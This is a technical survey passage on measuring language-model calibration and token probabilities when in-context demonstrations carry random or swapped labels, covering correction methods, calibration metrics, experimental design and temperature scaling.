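A model may lean towards one label regardless of the question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, near its end or common in training text. Reordering four demonstrations changed the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%.

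To estimate the leaning, they put an input with no content, such as "N/A", where the question would go. After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. They then divided each label's probability by the probability it had for "N/A" and chose the label with the highest result. For two labels, this subtracts a constant from the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{pos}}}{p_{\text{neg}}} - \log\frac{p^{\text{N/A}}_{\text{pos}}}{p^{\text{N/A}}_{\text{neg}}}.$$

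With a leaning of 61.8%, the constant is 0.48. This is larger than the log-odds of the film review at 0.60, which are 0.41, so it would change the review's label to "negative".

Zhao and colleagues named the procedure "contextual calibration" and noted that its goal differs from that of statistical calibration. It raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points in their tests, but it doesn't automatically produce usable confidences. Their general formula passes the divided probabilities through a softmax, a function that turns any set of scores into probabilities. With the 61.8% leaning, even if the model were completely certain of "positive", that label would be assigned a probability of only 0.83. The softmax doesn't change which label scores highest, but anyone who wants a probability should instead rescale the divided values to sum to one.

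"N/A" can carry content in some tasks. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes one in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, which pushes the model towards saying that one follows from the other, so the correction adds a new bias.

Halawi and colleagues avoid the artificial input by using the test questions. Their rule counts an answer as correct if the true label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. With $k$ labels, the threshold is the $(k-1)/k$ quantile, so with three labels the true label's probability has to be in the top third of that label's values. The rule assumes that the labels are equally common. If 90 of 100 reviews were positive, even a model that ranked every review perfectly would score 60%, because 40 of the positive reviews would fall below the median.

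Both corrections remove a pull that is the same for every question. Swapped labels instead pull the model towards "negative" on positive reviews and towards "positive" on negative ones. The next table gives the log-odds of "positive" for four invented reviews, first with a general pull of 2.5 towards "positive" and then with a pull of 2.5 towards the wrong label. The correction subtracts the median.

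| True label | No pull | General pull | Corrected | Pull towards wrong label | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 3 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| positive | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| negative | −2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| negative | −3 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Accuracy** | 100% | 75% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The general pull moves the median to 2.5, and subtracting the median restores the original values. The pull towards the wrong label leaves the median at zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. If accuracy remains low after the correction, the general pull can't explain it.

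The correction can also remove the effect under study. If a prompt's random labels happen to be mostly "negative", they mislead the model by creating this kind of leaning. Accuracy measured with the median rule might then not fall, even though a user who reads the top label would see more wrong answers.

### Repeated samples

If a provider returns only text, a researcher can ask the same question $n$ times and count how many of the sampled answers $\hat{y}_i$ match the chosen answer $\tilde{y}$. Xiong and colleagues use this share as a measure of confidence:

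$$C_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_i = \tilde{y}\}.$$

Counting matches with the true answer instead gives an estimate of the correct-label probability from the same samples.

Agreement among a few samples is an imprecise measure of confidence. If an answer's true probability is 0.60, at least four out of five samples will give that answer about a third of the time, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.60 could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about a hundred samples. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) notes that some methods save money by stopping as soon as the samples so far agree. That works for finding the majority answer, but it inflates agreement. At 0.60, the first three samples are unanimous 28% of the time.

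Agreement also depends on temperature. At a temperature of 0.3, a label with a probability of 0.60 turns up in 79% of samples.

Xiong and colleagues also vary the prompt between samples, either by paraphrasing the question or by adding a misleading cue such as "I think the answer might be ...", assuming that a confident model will keep its answer. In a study of misleading prompts, using such cues to measure confidence would mix the treatment with the measurement. A low score could mean that the model was unsure to begin with or that it gives way to hints.

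### Stated confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is, which requires only text access. The number refers to the answer's meaning, so the answer's wording doesn't matter. Xiong and colleagues tested this method on five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The stated values were mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and on school arithmetic problems the answers were right much less often than the values implied. Because the models use so little of the scale, the stated values may not reflect a modest loss of confidence. A prompt can also manipulate the stated number directly.

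Researchers have tried several ways of asking a model for its confidence. In one, the model gives a confidence for each step of its reasoning, and the product is the overall confidence. Five steps at 95% each give 77%, so the result depends partly on how many steps the model writes. Another method samples several answers and weights each by its stated confidence. The weighting changes little when all the stated values are high. If three answers are "positive" at 90% and two are "negative" at 80%, the weighted share for "positive" is 0.63, compared with 0.60 for a plain count.

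In a third version, the model answers in one conversation and judges the answer in a new one. When the first prompt contains misleading examples, the experimenter has to decide whether to repeat them in the second conversation. If the experimenter leaves them out, the model states its confidence without the misleading examples in its context.

Xiong and colleagues found that methods that read token probabilities did better than methods that don't, but not by much. In one example, the scores were 0.605 and 0.522 on a measure of how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance is 0.5, so neither score is good. The models tested were from 2023 or earlier, and current models may differ.

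*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) combines asking the model with reading its token probabilities. The model is given a question and a proposed answer, and is asked whether the answer is true or false. Its confidence is the probability of the "True" option. When half of the proposed answers were correct, a 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated. Models trained further on human feedback were much worse calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86, largely fixed this.

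### Answers after written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer token then depends on the chain as well as the prompt. If $r$ is a possible chain, the probability that the model ends up with answer $a$ is

$$p(a \mid C, x) = \sum_r p(r \mid C, x) \, p(a \mid C, x, r).$$

The final token's probability shows only how likely the answer is given the one chain of thought that preceded it. Suppose 19 out of 20 chains correctly conclude that a film review is positive when the demonstrations have correct labels, but only 12 out of 20 do when the labels are swapped. If the model gives the answer its chain reached with probability 0.99, the final token's probability is 0.99 under both prompts. The chance of a right answer, however, has fallen from about 0.94 to 0.60, and only sampling whole chains repeatedly would reveal the drop.

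Experiments support the concern. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a small test on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The model reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, with all its earlier text still in view. The log-probability of its answer started clearly below zero and moved close to zero, meaning near certainty, after one round. On a set of image questions, reasoning chains that mentioned the eventual answer more often also tended to produce a higher final probability, even when the answer was wrong.

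*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes a similar point about text models and scores only the reasoning, cutting the output at the marker where the answer begins. A common measure for this gives every position $i$ in the chain a value based on its $K$ most probable tokens:

$$c_i = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \log P_i(j).$$

The confidence value is low when the probability is spread evenly and high when one token dominates. With $K = 2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which uses $K = 20$, reports that the value spikes where the final answer first appears in the chain and shows no consistent pattern elsewhere. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) predicts whether the final answer is right using only the sequence of these values, without the question,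 the text or the answer.

These values describe the certainty of each next token, so a model that writes fluently towards a wrong conclusion can still score highly. Length may also confound the scores. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* cites evidence that shorter chains are more often correct, so a score that tracked length would predict correctness to some extent without measuring confidence.

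### Which current models return token probabilities?

OpenAI's API has an option that returns logprobs, but *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove it unless they set reasoning effort to "none". As of October 2026, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accepted "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did not. By November, OpenAI had added GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the models that reject "none", so these probably return no logprobs either. Logprobs from the models that accept "none" describe the model with reasoning off, and it may react differently to misleading examples with reasoning on.

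Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 and later withdrew them from newer models. When J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that Google had intentionally stopped returning them for the 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but it fits the error message in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, which states that Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro don't support the feature.

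Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) from late September to early November announce no option for token probabilities. Reasoning is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

Researchers can't score the reasoning of OpenAI's models because the API doesn't return the reasoning tokens. For the strongest closed models, they are mostly left with repeated samples and stated confidence, and they have limited control over the sampling. OpenAI has developers remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, and Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error when a request sets it. Researchers can still compare true and misleading prompts on the same model, but if one model's samples agree more often than another's, the cause could be different sampling settings.

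## How is calibration measured when the prompt may mislead?

A single answer is either right or wrong, so researchers can only check whether confidence matches accuracy over a set of answers. Every calibration score averages or groups these answers in some way. False demonstrations can lower confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones, and these changes cancel in some averages.

### Five scores

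For each question $i$ of $N$, let $c_i$ be the model's confidence in its answer, let $a_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p_i$ be the correct-label probability.

The signed confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - a_i).$$

It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into $M$ bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average these gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

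$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, use ten bins, which is common.

The Brier score and log loss are computed from the probability of the correct label. For two labels they are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i.$$

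(Some papers add up the squared errors of both labels, which doubles the Brier score.)

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and random confidences would give 0.5.

The next table gives these scores for the five questions with margins of 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and −1, before and after a misleading context subtracts 1.2 from each margin.

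| Score | After true demonstrations | After the shift of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Signed gap | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| ECE, one bin | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Log loss | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0 |

The correct label lost probability on all five questions, but the model's mean confidence moved closer to its accuracy. The model was initially overconfident by six points, and the misleading context lowered its mean confidence by ten. With a shift of 0.9, mean confidence would match accuracy almost exactly, although the Brier score would rise to 0.20. Misleading context can therefore lower the probability of the correct label without making average calibration worse.

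Using ten bins reverses the result, but five questions are too few for ten bins. After the shift, every answer has a bin to itself, so ECE is the average distance between each answer's confidence and 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. For two labels, that equals one minus the mean correct-label probability. The number of bins matters less with hundreds of questions, but *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that it still matters. The paper adds that a model that is nearly always right can get a low ECE by giving every answer the same high confidence. If our model gave all five answers a confidence of 0.80, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding the one wrong answer.

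ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which is why *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the signed gap separately. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), corrupting 10% of a classifier's training labels barely changed its ECE, which was 7.0% with clean labels and 6.4% with corrupted ones. But the signed gap went from +6.6 to −4.6 points, meaning the classifier had changed from overconfident to underconfident.

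The Brier score and log loss get worse when the correct label's probability drops, but they don't measure calibration alone. Both also get worse when the questions are harder, even for a perfectly calibrated model. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2024) therefore also reports a skill score, which compares the Brier score with that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. On the five questions, a constant confidence of 0.80 has a Brier score of 0.16, so the model's score is 26% better than the constant's before the shift and 44% worse after it.

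Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. The one wrong answer already accounts for 74% of the total log loss before the shift. A question whose correct label gets a probability of 0.001 would add 6.9 to that total, whereas a single question can add at most 1 to the total squared error.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, so a model can have a good AUROC and very poor calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) nevertheless labels its AUROC results "calibration". In the table, AUROC falls from 1 to 0 because of a single wrong answer, whose confidence exceeds that of all four right answers once the shift is larger than 1. AUROC is undefined when every answer is wrong, as after the shift of 3.5.

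### Designing the comparison

An experiment on misleading labels should ask the same questions under at least four conditions:

| Condition | Demonstrations | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | none | Shows what the model does without demonstrations |
| Clean control | true labels | Shows the effect of the format, length and inputs |
| Random labels | same inputs, labels drawn at random | Removes the relation between inputs and labels |
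| Permuted labels | same inputs, labels swapped by one rule | Replaces the relation with a false one |

The demonstrations in the last three should match in number, order and wording, so that only the labels differ. Even then, changing the labels can also change how often each label appears and which one comes last. For example, if three of four reviews are positive, swapping the labels makes "negative" the most frequent label. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent or near the end of the prompt, so the experimenter should balance the labels and vary the order so that each label comes last equally often.

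Zhang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B was less accurate and less well calibrated on film reviews when its prompt repeated one demonstration eight times than when it contained eight different ones. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 82.0%, and ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.111. A prompt with eight different, correctly labelled examples is therefore a poor control for one that repeats a single mislabelled example eight times, because the repetition alone could account for some of the difference.

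Tests of false passages also need a control of the same length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave models a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two more passages, and asked them to state their confidence. When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, AUROC fell by 9.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 16.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Irrelevant passages lowered it by 8.6% and 15.7%. Almost all of the drop could therefore have come from adding text, whether or not the text was false. Mean confidence stayed about the same with false passages but rose with irrelevant ones, so false passages lowered confidence only in comparison with irrelevant ones.

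Each condition also needs many draws of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaMA-30B, given one true demonstration, had a mean accuracy of 69.6% on CB, a task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. The standard deviation over repetitions was 30.4 points, so a single draw could have given almost any result. The experimenter should use each set of demonstrations in all three labelled conditions, so that an unusually helpful or confusing set affects them equally.

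With question $i$ and demonstration set $j$, the basic measurement is then a paired change in margin:

$$\Delta_{ij} = m_{ij}^{\text{misleading}} - m_{ij}^{\text{clean}}.$$

Margins are better than probabilities here because the size of a drop in probability depends on the starting probability. Averaging the changes separately for each true label also helps, because it distinguishes a general push towards one label from the effect of a swapped rule.

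These changes are not independent observations. Suppose that an experimenter asks 300 questions with each of 20 demonstration sets, which gives 6,000 values of $\Delta_{ij}$. Some questions are easier to shift than others, and some sets mislead more than others. If the standard deviation is $\sigma_q$ across questions, $\sigma_d$ across demonstration sets and $\sigma_e$ for whatever remains, the standard error of the mean change is

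$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{QD}},$$

where $Q$ is the number of questions and $D$ the number of sets. With standard deviations of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, this comes to 0.13. Treating all 6,000 values as independent would give 0.018, and so an interval seven times too narrow. Doubling the number of questions would only reduce the error to 0.12, while doubling the number of demonstration sets would reduce it to 0.10. ECE and AUROC have no such simple formula, but the experimenter can resample whole questions and whole demonstration sets many times, keep the clean and misleading results for each pair together, and see how much the score varies.

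Detecting small effects on accuracy takes many questions. Min and colleagues found that replacing true labels with random ones lowered accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.6 points, whatever the number of demonstrations. If 30 of 300 answers change between right and wrong, in either direction, the standard error of the accuracy difference is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the drops they found.

Finally, results for answers that stayed the same should be reported separately from results for answers that flipped. A mean over both could combine right answers that became less certain with wrong answers that became more certain. But the answers that stayed the same are a biased sample, since they tend to be the ones that started with large margins or that the context affected least. Their average drop in margin may therefore understate the effect. Grouping all the questions by their margins with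 true demonstrations avoids this. Those margins should preferably come from a separate draw of true demonstrations, so that chance variation in one measurement doesn't affect both a question's group and its measured change. A second draw also gives a baseline for flips, since some answers change even from one set of true demonstrations to another.

### True demonstrations change calibration too

If calibration differs between a prompt with one false demonstration and a prompt with none, the false label may not be the cause, because adding a true demonstration can also change calibration. Zhang and colleagues showed this by testing LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on classification and reasoning tasks, using zero to eight true demonstrations and repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter model on film reviews (SST-2), news topics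 (AG News) and two tasks about whether one text follows from another (RTE and CB).

| True demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy | 0.483 | 0.799 | 0.877 | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.954 |
| SST-2, ECE | 0.038 | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.064 |
| AG News, ECE | 0.067 | 0.105 | 0.225 | 0.158 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| RTE, ECE | 0.068 | 0.075 | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
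| CB, ECE | 0.133 | 0.218 | 0.172 | 0.197 | 0.202 | 0.215 |

On film reviews, the first true demonstration raised accuracy by 32 points and nearly quadrupled the calibration error. The error then fell as the model saw more demonstrations. On AG News and RTE, the error also rose and then fell, but it peaked later. On CB, it was still high after eight demonstrations.

The pattern does not always hold. For the 30-billion-parameter model on AG News, the first demonstration cut ECE from 0.261 to 0.043. Without demonstrations, the model was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.21 and an accuracy of 0.37. With one demonstration, its mean confidence was 0.82 and its accuracy was 0.83. The recovery at eight demonstrations is also uncertain for this model on film reviews, because the paper reports its ECE as 0.080 in one table and 0.287 in another, with the same accuracy in both.

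Flan-T5-large, a Google model trained to follow instructions, also had mixed results. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that adding true demonstrations to the prompt clearly lowered ECE on only two of seven datasets. On a film review task with five labels, ECE rose from 0.142 to 0.183. Their SST-2 result, though, can't be right as printed. They report an ECE of 0.915 with 95% accuracy and a log loss of 0.135. A log loss that low means the average correct-label probability is at least 0.87, and with two labels ECE cannot exceed one minus that average, or 0.13. Relying on their other two-label results without recomputing them would be unwise.

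More recent models still show erratic calibration. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B, a small Gemma 4 model and Gemini 2.5 Flash with true demonstrations. On some tasks, ECE got worse with more examples even though accuracy was stable. Across the three open models and all tasks, ECE averaged 19.0% for prompts with 3 to 10 demonstrations and 18.1% for prompts with 5 to 15. These averages start at three demonstrations, so they can't confirm the jump that Zhang and colleagues saw between zero and one.

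The choice of true demonstrations also affects calibration. When Dhar and colleagues picked the examples most similar to the question instead of random ones, the average ECE of Phi-4-mini fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. If a study picked its true demonstrations at random but its misleading ones by similarity, the difference in selection could hide the harm from false labels.

### Which answer counts as correct?

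Every score except mean confidence depends on which answer counts as correct. In the film example, after forty demonstrations with swapped labels, the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.90 for "A warm and clever film". The experimenter can score this against the review's actual sentiment, which is positive, or against the demonstrated rule, under which the correct label is "negative".

| | Scored against the world | Scored against the rule |
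|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | right |
| Correct-label probability | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Squared error | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Log loss | 2.30 | 0.11 |

One reason to score answers against the correct labels is that most wrong labels in prompts are mistakes. Someone who pastes in mislabelled reviews usually still wants to know whether customers are happy. If the output is a factual claim or a medical label, adopting the error does harm, however consistently the prompt repeated it. The correct labels also stay the same across all four conditions, so differences in scores come from the model and not from a change in the scoring method.

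The case for scoring against the rule is that the user may have intended the unusual labels, in which case a model that ignores forty consistent examples has failed to follow instructions. Some models do learn swapped labels when they have enough examples. To test whether the others fail only because they generally prefer one label, Kossen and colleagues applied label-bias correction to their swapped-label experiments. The correction made almost no difference for Falcon-40B on film reviews and helped LLaMA models only slightly on two other tasks. A large gap between true and swapped labels remained at the longest prompts.

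If the labels in a prompt are random, a model predicting the next label should give each of the two options a probability of 0.50. Partly wrong labels also lower the appropriate confidence. Suppose that twelve of sixteen labels are true, and that the model correctly infers both the sentiment of each review and the error rate of the labels. It should then give the true sentiment a probability of 0.75 as the next label. Scored against the true sentiment, its answers are all correct, so it looks underconfident by 25 percentage points. But it is perfectly calibrated against new labels with the same error rate, because its answers match them 75% of the time. The model may be estimating what label the prompt's author would write next, while the experimenter is scoring it on whether the review is positive.

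For contradictory passages, Liu and colleagues propose another target. Since the model can't reliably tell which passage is true, they argue, it should rely on what it learned in training and give roughly the answer and confidence it would have given with no passages. This protects the model from false text, but it also makes the model ignore a true passage that appears next to a false one. The resulting confidence is calibrated only if the model was calibrated without passages.

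The experimenter should decide before seeing the results whether to score against the true label or the label implied by the misleading examples, based on the purpose of the experiment. Both scores use the same probabilities, so calculating both requires no further model runs. With three rotated labels, scoring against both also shows how much probability went to the third label, which is wrong by either standard.

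### Can a correction fitted on clean prompts be reused?

The usual way to repair calibration is temperature scaling. A researcher takes questions with known answers, finds the temperature $T$ that minimizes log loss when each margin $m$ is replaced by $m/T$, and uses the same $T$ on new questions.

On the five questions, the best temperature after true demonstrations is 0.94, so the model needs almost no correction. After the shift of 1.2, the best temperature is 2.5. Applying the original temperature of 0.94 to the shifted margins raises log loss from 0.72 to 0.74, while the refitted temperature lowers it to 0.65. But the refitted temperature also lowers mean confidence to 0.62 while accuracy stays at 0.80, so the signed gap widens from −0.04 to −0.18. The AUROC stays at 0 because dividing every margin by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the wrong answer still has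 the highest confidence. To undo the shift, the researcher would have to add 1.2 to the correct label's margin, which requires knowing the correct label.

Temperatures transfer poorly even between prompts with true demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives the model's ECE with one demonstration after several corrections.

| Correction | SST-2 | CB | RTE | AG News |
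|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.223 | 0.316 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| Temperature fitted with no demonstrations | 0.216 | 0.252 | 0.112 | 0.087 |
| Temperature fitted with one demonstration | 0.197 | 0.357 | 0.115 | 0.074 |
| Temperature fitted separately for each prompt | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Scaling-binning fitted with no demonstrations | 0.062 | 0.130 | 0.083 | 0.013 |

A temperature fitted without demonstrations barely improved calibration on SST-2 and worsened it on AG News. Refitting it for each prompt worked better on three of the four tasks, but still left large calibration errors on two of them. Scaling-binning, which rescales the confidences and then replaces each with the average of its bin, did much better. But the averaging can erase differences in confidence between right and wrong answers, and ECE doesn't penalize that. Comparing AUROC or Brier scores before and after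 the correction would show whether those differences remain.

Other evidence suggests that a fitted temperature is reliable as long as the data come from the same dataset. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures for content moderation on random halves of a dataset and tested them on the other halves. For Qwen2.5-32B, the temperature was 5.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3 over 20 splits, and ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.038. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a fitted temperature as highly specific to its dataset. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that scaling worked outside its original domain for Qwen2.5 and Mistral v0.3, but brought no significant improvement for Llama 3.1.

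A direct test would fit a temperature on clean demonstrations, then apply it unchanged to the same kind of questions when the demonstrations have random or permuted labels. No published experiment seems to have done this. In the closest one, Sicilia and colleagues used simulated users to suggest right or wrong answers to open models. They adjusted the models' confidence scores with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset. They compared a single fit for all prompts with a fit whose slope and offset depended on whether the user had made a suggestion. If one correction suited both kinds of prompt, the second fit would have no advantage.

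In question answering, when every suggestion was right, the skill score rose from 2.0% with the single fit to 13.1% with separate fits. When every suggestion was wrong, it rose only from 6.5% to 7.3%. In a second task, predicting how conversations would end, the gain with wrong suggestions was larger, from 1.0% to 6.7%. So a correction that ignores the suggestion can be less accurate, but the evidence for this is weakest for misleading suggestions in question answering. Sicilia and colleagues also refitted both versions for each proportion of right suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how a correction fitted only on clean prompts would have performed.

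A model's confidence can be recalibrated for each prompt using the demonstrations in it, but this assumes that their labels are true. As the model reads the demonstrations, it predicts each label from the demonstrations before it, and a researcher can compare these predictions with the labels given. Dhar and colleagues used these comparisons to fit a temperature, which reduced the average ECE of Phi-4-mini from 25.7% to 9.1%. A small network trained on the same comparisons to estimate confidence reduced it to 7.2%. If all the labels are swapped and the model still predicts the real sentiment, every prediction is counted as wrong, and the fitted temperature will push the model's confidence towards 0.50 even though its answers are right. Both methods calibrate the model to the rule shown in the prompt, and Dhar and colleagues tested them only with true labels.

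Misleading prompts can also be used to correct a model's confidence on a clean prompt. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, first ask a question normally, then repeat it with distractors, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. They measure how often the answer changes, weighted by the model's confidence in the new answer, and how far its average confidence moves. They then multiply the original confidence by a factor between 0 and 1, which is smaller for less stable answers. Over seven tasks and six models, this cut average ECE from 23% to 7%. Because the factor is never above 1, the method can't help an underconfident model. The 7% was measured on answers to the clean prompts, so it doesn't show how well calibrated a model is when the user's prompt already contains misleading text.

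## What do wrong or misleading demonstrations do to accuracy and probability?

An influential 2022 experiment found that replacing the labels in demonstrations with random ones lowered accuracy by only a few points, which suggested that the labels hardly matter. Later experiments found much larger drops on some tasks. The early studies recorded only which answers were right, so they could not show whether the models became less certain.

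### Do random labels lower accuracy?

Min and colleagues ran the 2022 experiment on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3, although GPT-3 and one other model answered only six of the datasets. Each model scored the labels in two ways: directly, and by the reversed method, which uses the probability of the input given the label. With random labels, scores fell by 0 to 5 points. The average fall was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. (The classification scores are macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.)

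They also made every label wrong and measured how much of the gain from demonstrations remained. For example, if a model scores 40 with no demonstrations, 60 with correctly labelled ones and 58.4 with wrongly labelled ones, it keeps 92% of the gain. MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to use demonstrations, kept 92% of the gain in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% in multiple choice, but its classification score fell by nearly 10%.

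Other changes to the demonstrations reduced performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source reduced it by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points under direct scoring. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mostly show a model the kind of text, labels and format used in the task, and that the model has already learned from training which label belongs to which input.

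The losses might be larger in other settings, for two reasons. MetaICL lost less than one point with random labels, and Min and colleagues suspect that its special training had encouraged it to ignore the pairing of inputs and labels. Several models with direct scoring were also no better than guessing on many classification datasets, even with true labels, so random labels could hardly lower their accuracy there.

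*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the small losses. Four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B Chat, wrote their answers as text, with and without five demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the models often wrote answers that the scoring script could not count, such as "neutral" when the only options were "positive" and "negative". Demonstrations prevented most of these unusable answers, and worked about equally well when all their labels were wrong.

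To isolate the rest of the benefit, Long and colleagues looked only at questions where the model gave a valid label both times. They subtracted the number of answers that went from right to wrong from the number that went from wrong to right, then divided by the total number of questions. Wrong labels sharply reduced this part of the gain, but it was small to begin with, so the overall score fell less.

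In terms of probabilities, this would mean that false demonstrations raise the total probability of the labels, $M$, about as much as true ones do, and that the harm appears in how the model divides that probability between the labels. Long and colleagues did not test this directly, since they recorded no probabilities. Their explanation also can't account for all of Min and colleagues' results, because Min and colleagues always picked the most probable label from a fixed set, so their models could not give an invalid answer.

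### Differences between tasks

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averaging over datasets had hidden large losses on some of them. They introduced two measures. The first, label-correctness sensitivity, is the slope $\beta_1$ of a straight line fitted to a model's performance $y$ as the percentage of correct labels $s$ varies:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s.$$

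In their own setup, the average sensitivity over 17 classification datasets was 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 31 points between prompts with only true labels and prompts with only false ones. On individual datasets, sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, on a hate speech task. A slope of 0.815 implies that accuracy fell by about 80 points, from above 80% to below 20%. That is far worse than guessing between two labels, so the model must have been following the false labels.

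The other measure is the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER. It expresses the loss from random labels as a share of the gain from true demonstrations:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{true}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{true}} - y_{\text{none}}}.$$

If accuracy is 80% with true labels, 70% with random labels and 50% without demonstrations, the ratio is the 10-point gain from correct labels divided by the 30-point gain from demonstrations, or 0.33. A third of the benefit came from the labels being right. The ratio is unreliable when demonstrations barely help. With accuracies of 52%, 50% and 51%, it is 2, which Yoo and colleagues would cap at 1, even though accuracy was only two points higher with true labels than with random ones.

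Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and scoring. In one comparison, Yoo and colleagues used direct scoring instead of the reversed method, accuracy instead of macro-F1, and 17 datasets instead of five, and the effect of wrong labels became much larger. They found that the reversed method and label-bias correction both make models less sensitive to wrong labels. Where sensitivity was below 0.1, the models usually struggled to do the task at all. Averaging over many such tasks will make wrong labels look nearly harmless.

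The straight line has accuracy falling by the same amount with each additional wrong label, so a slope of 0.309 predicts a loss of three points when 10% of the labels are wrong. But if the first wrong labels only shrink the model's margins, accuracy may not fall until many more labels are wrong.

### What random labels do to the probabilities

Kossen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They measured accuracy, log likelihood and entropy on nine tasks for ten open 2023 models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families.

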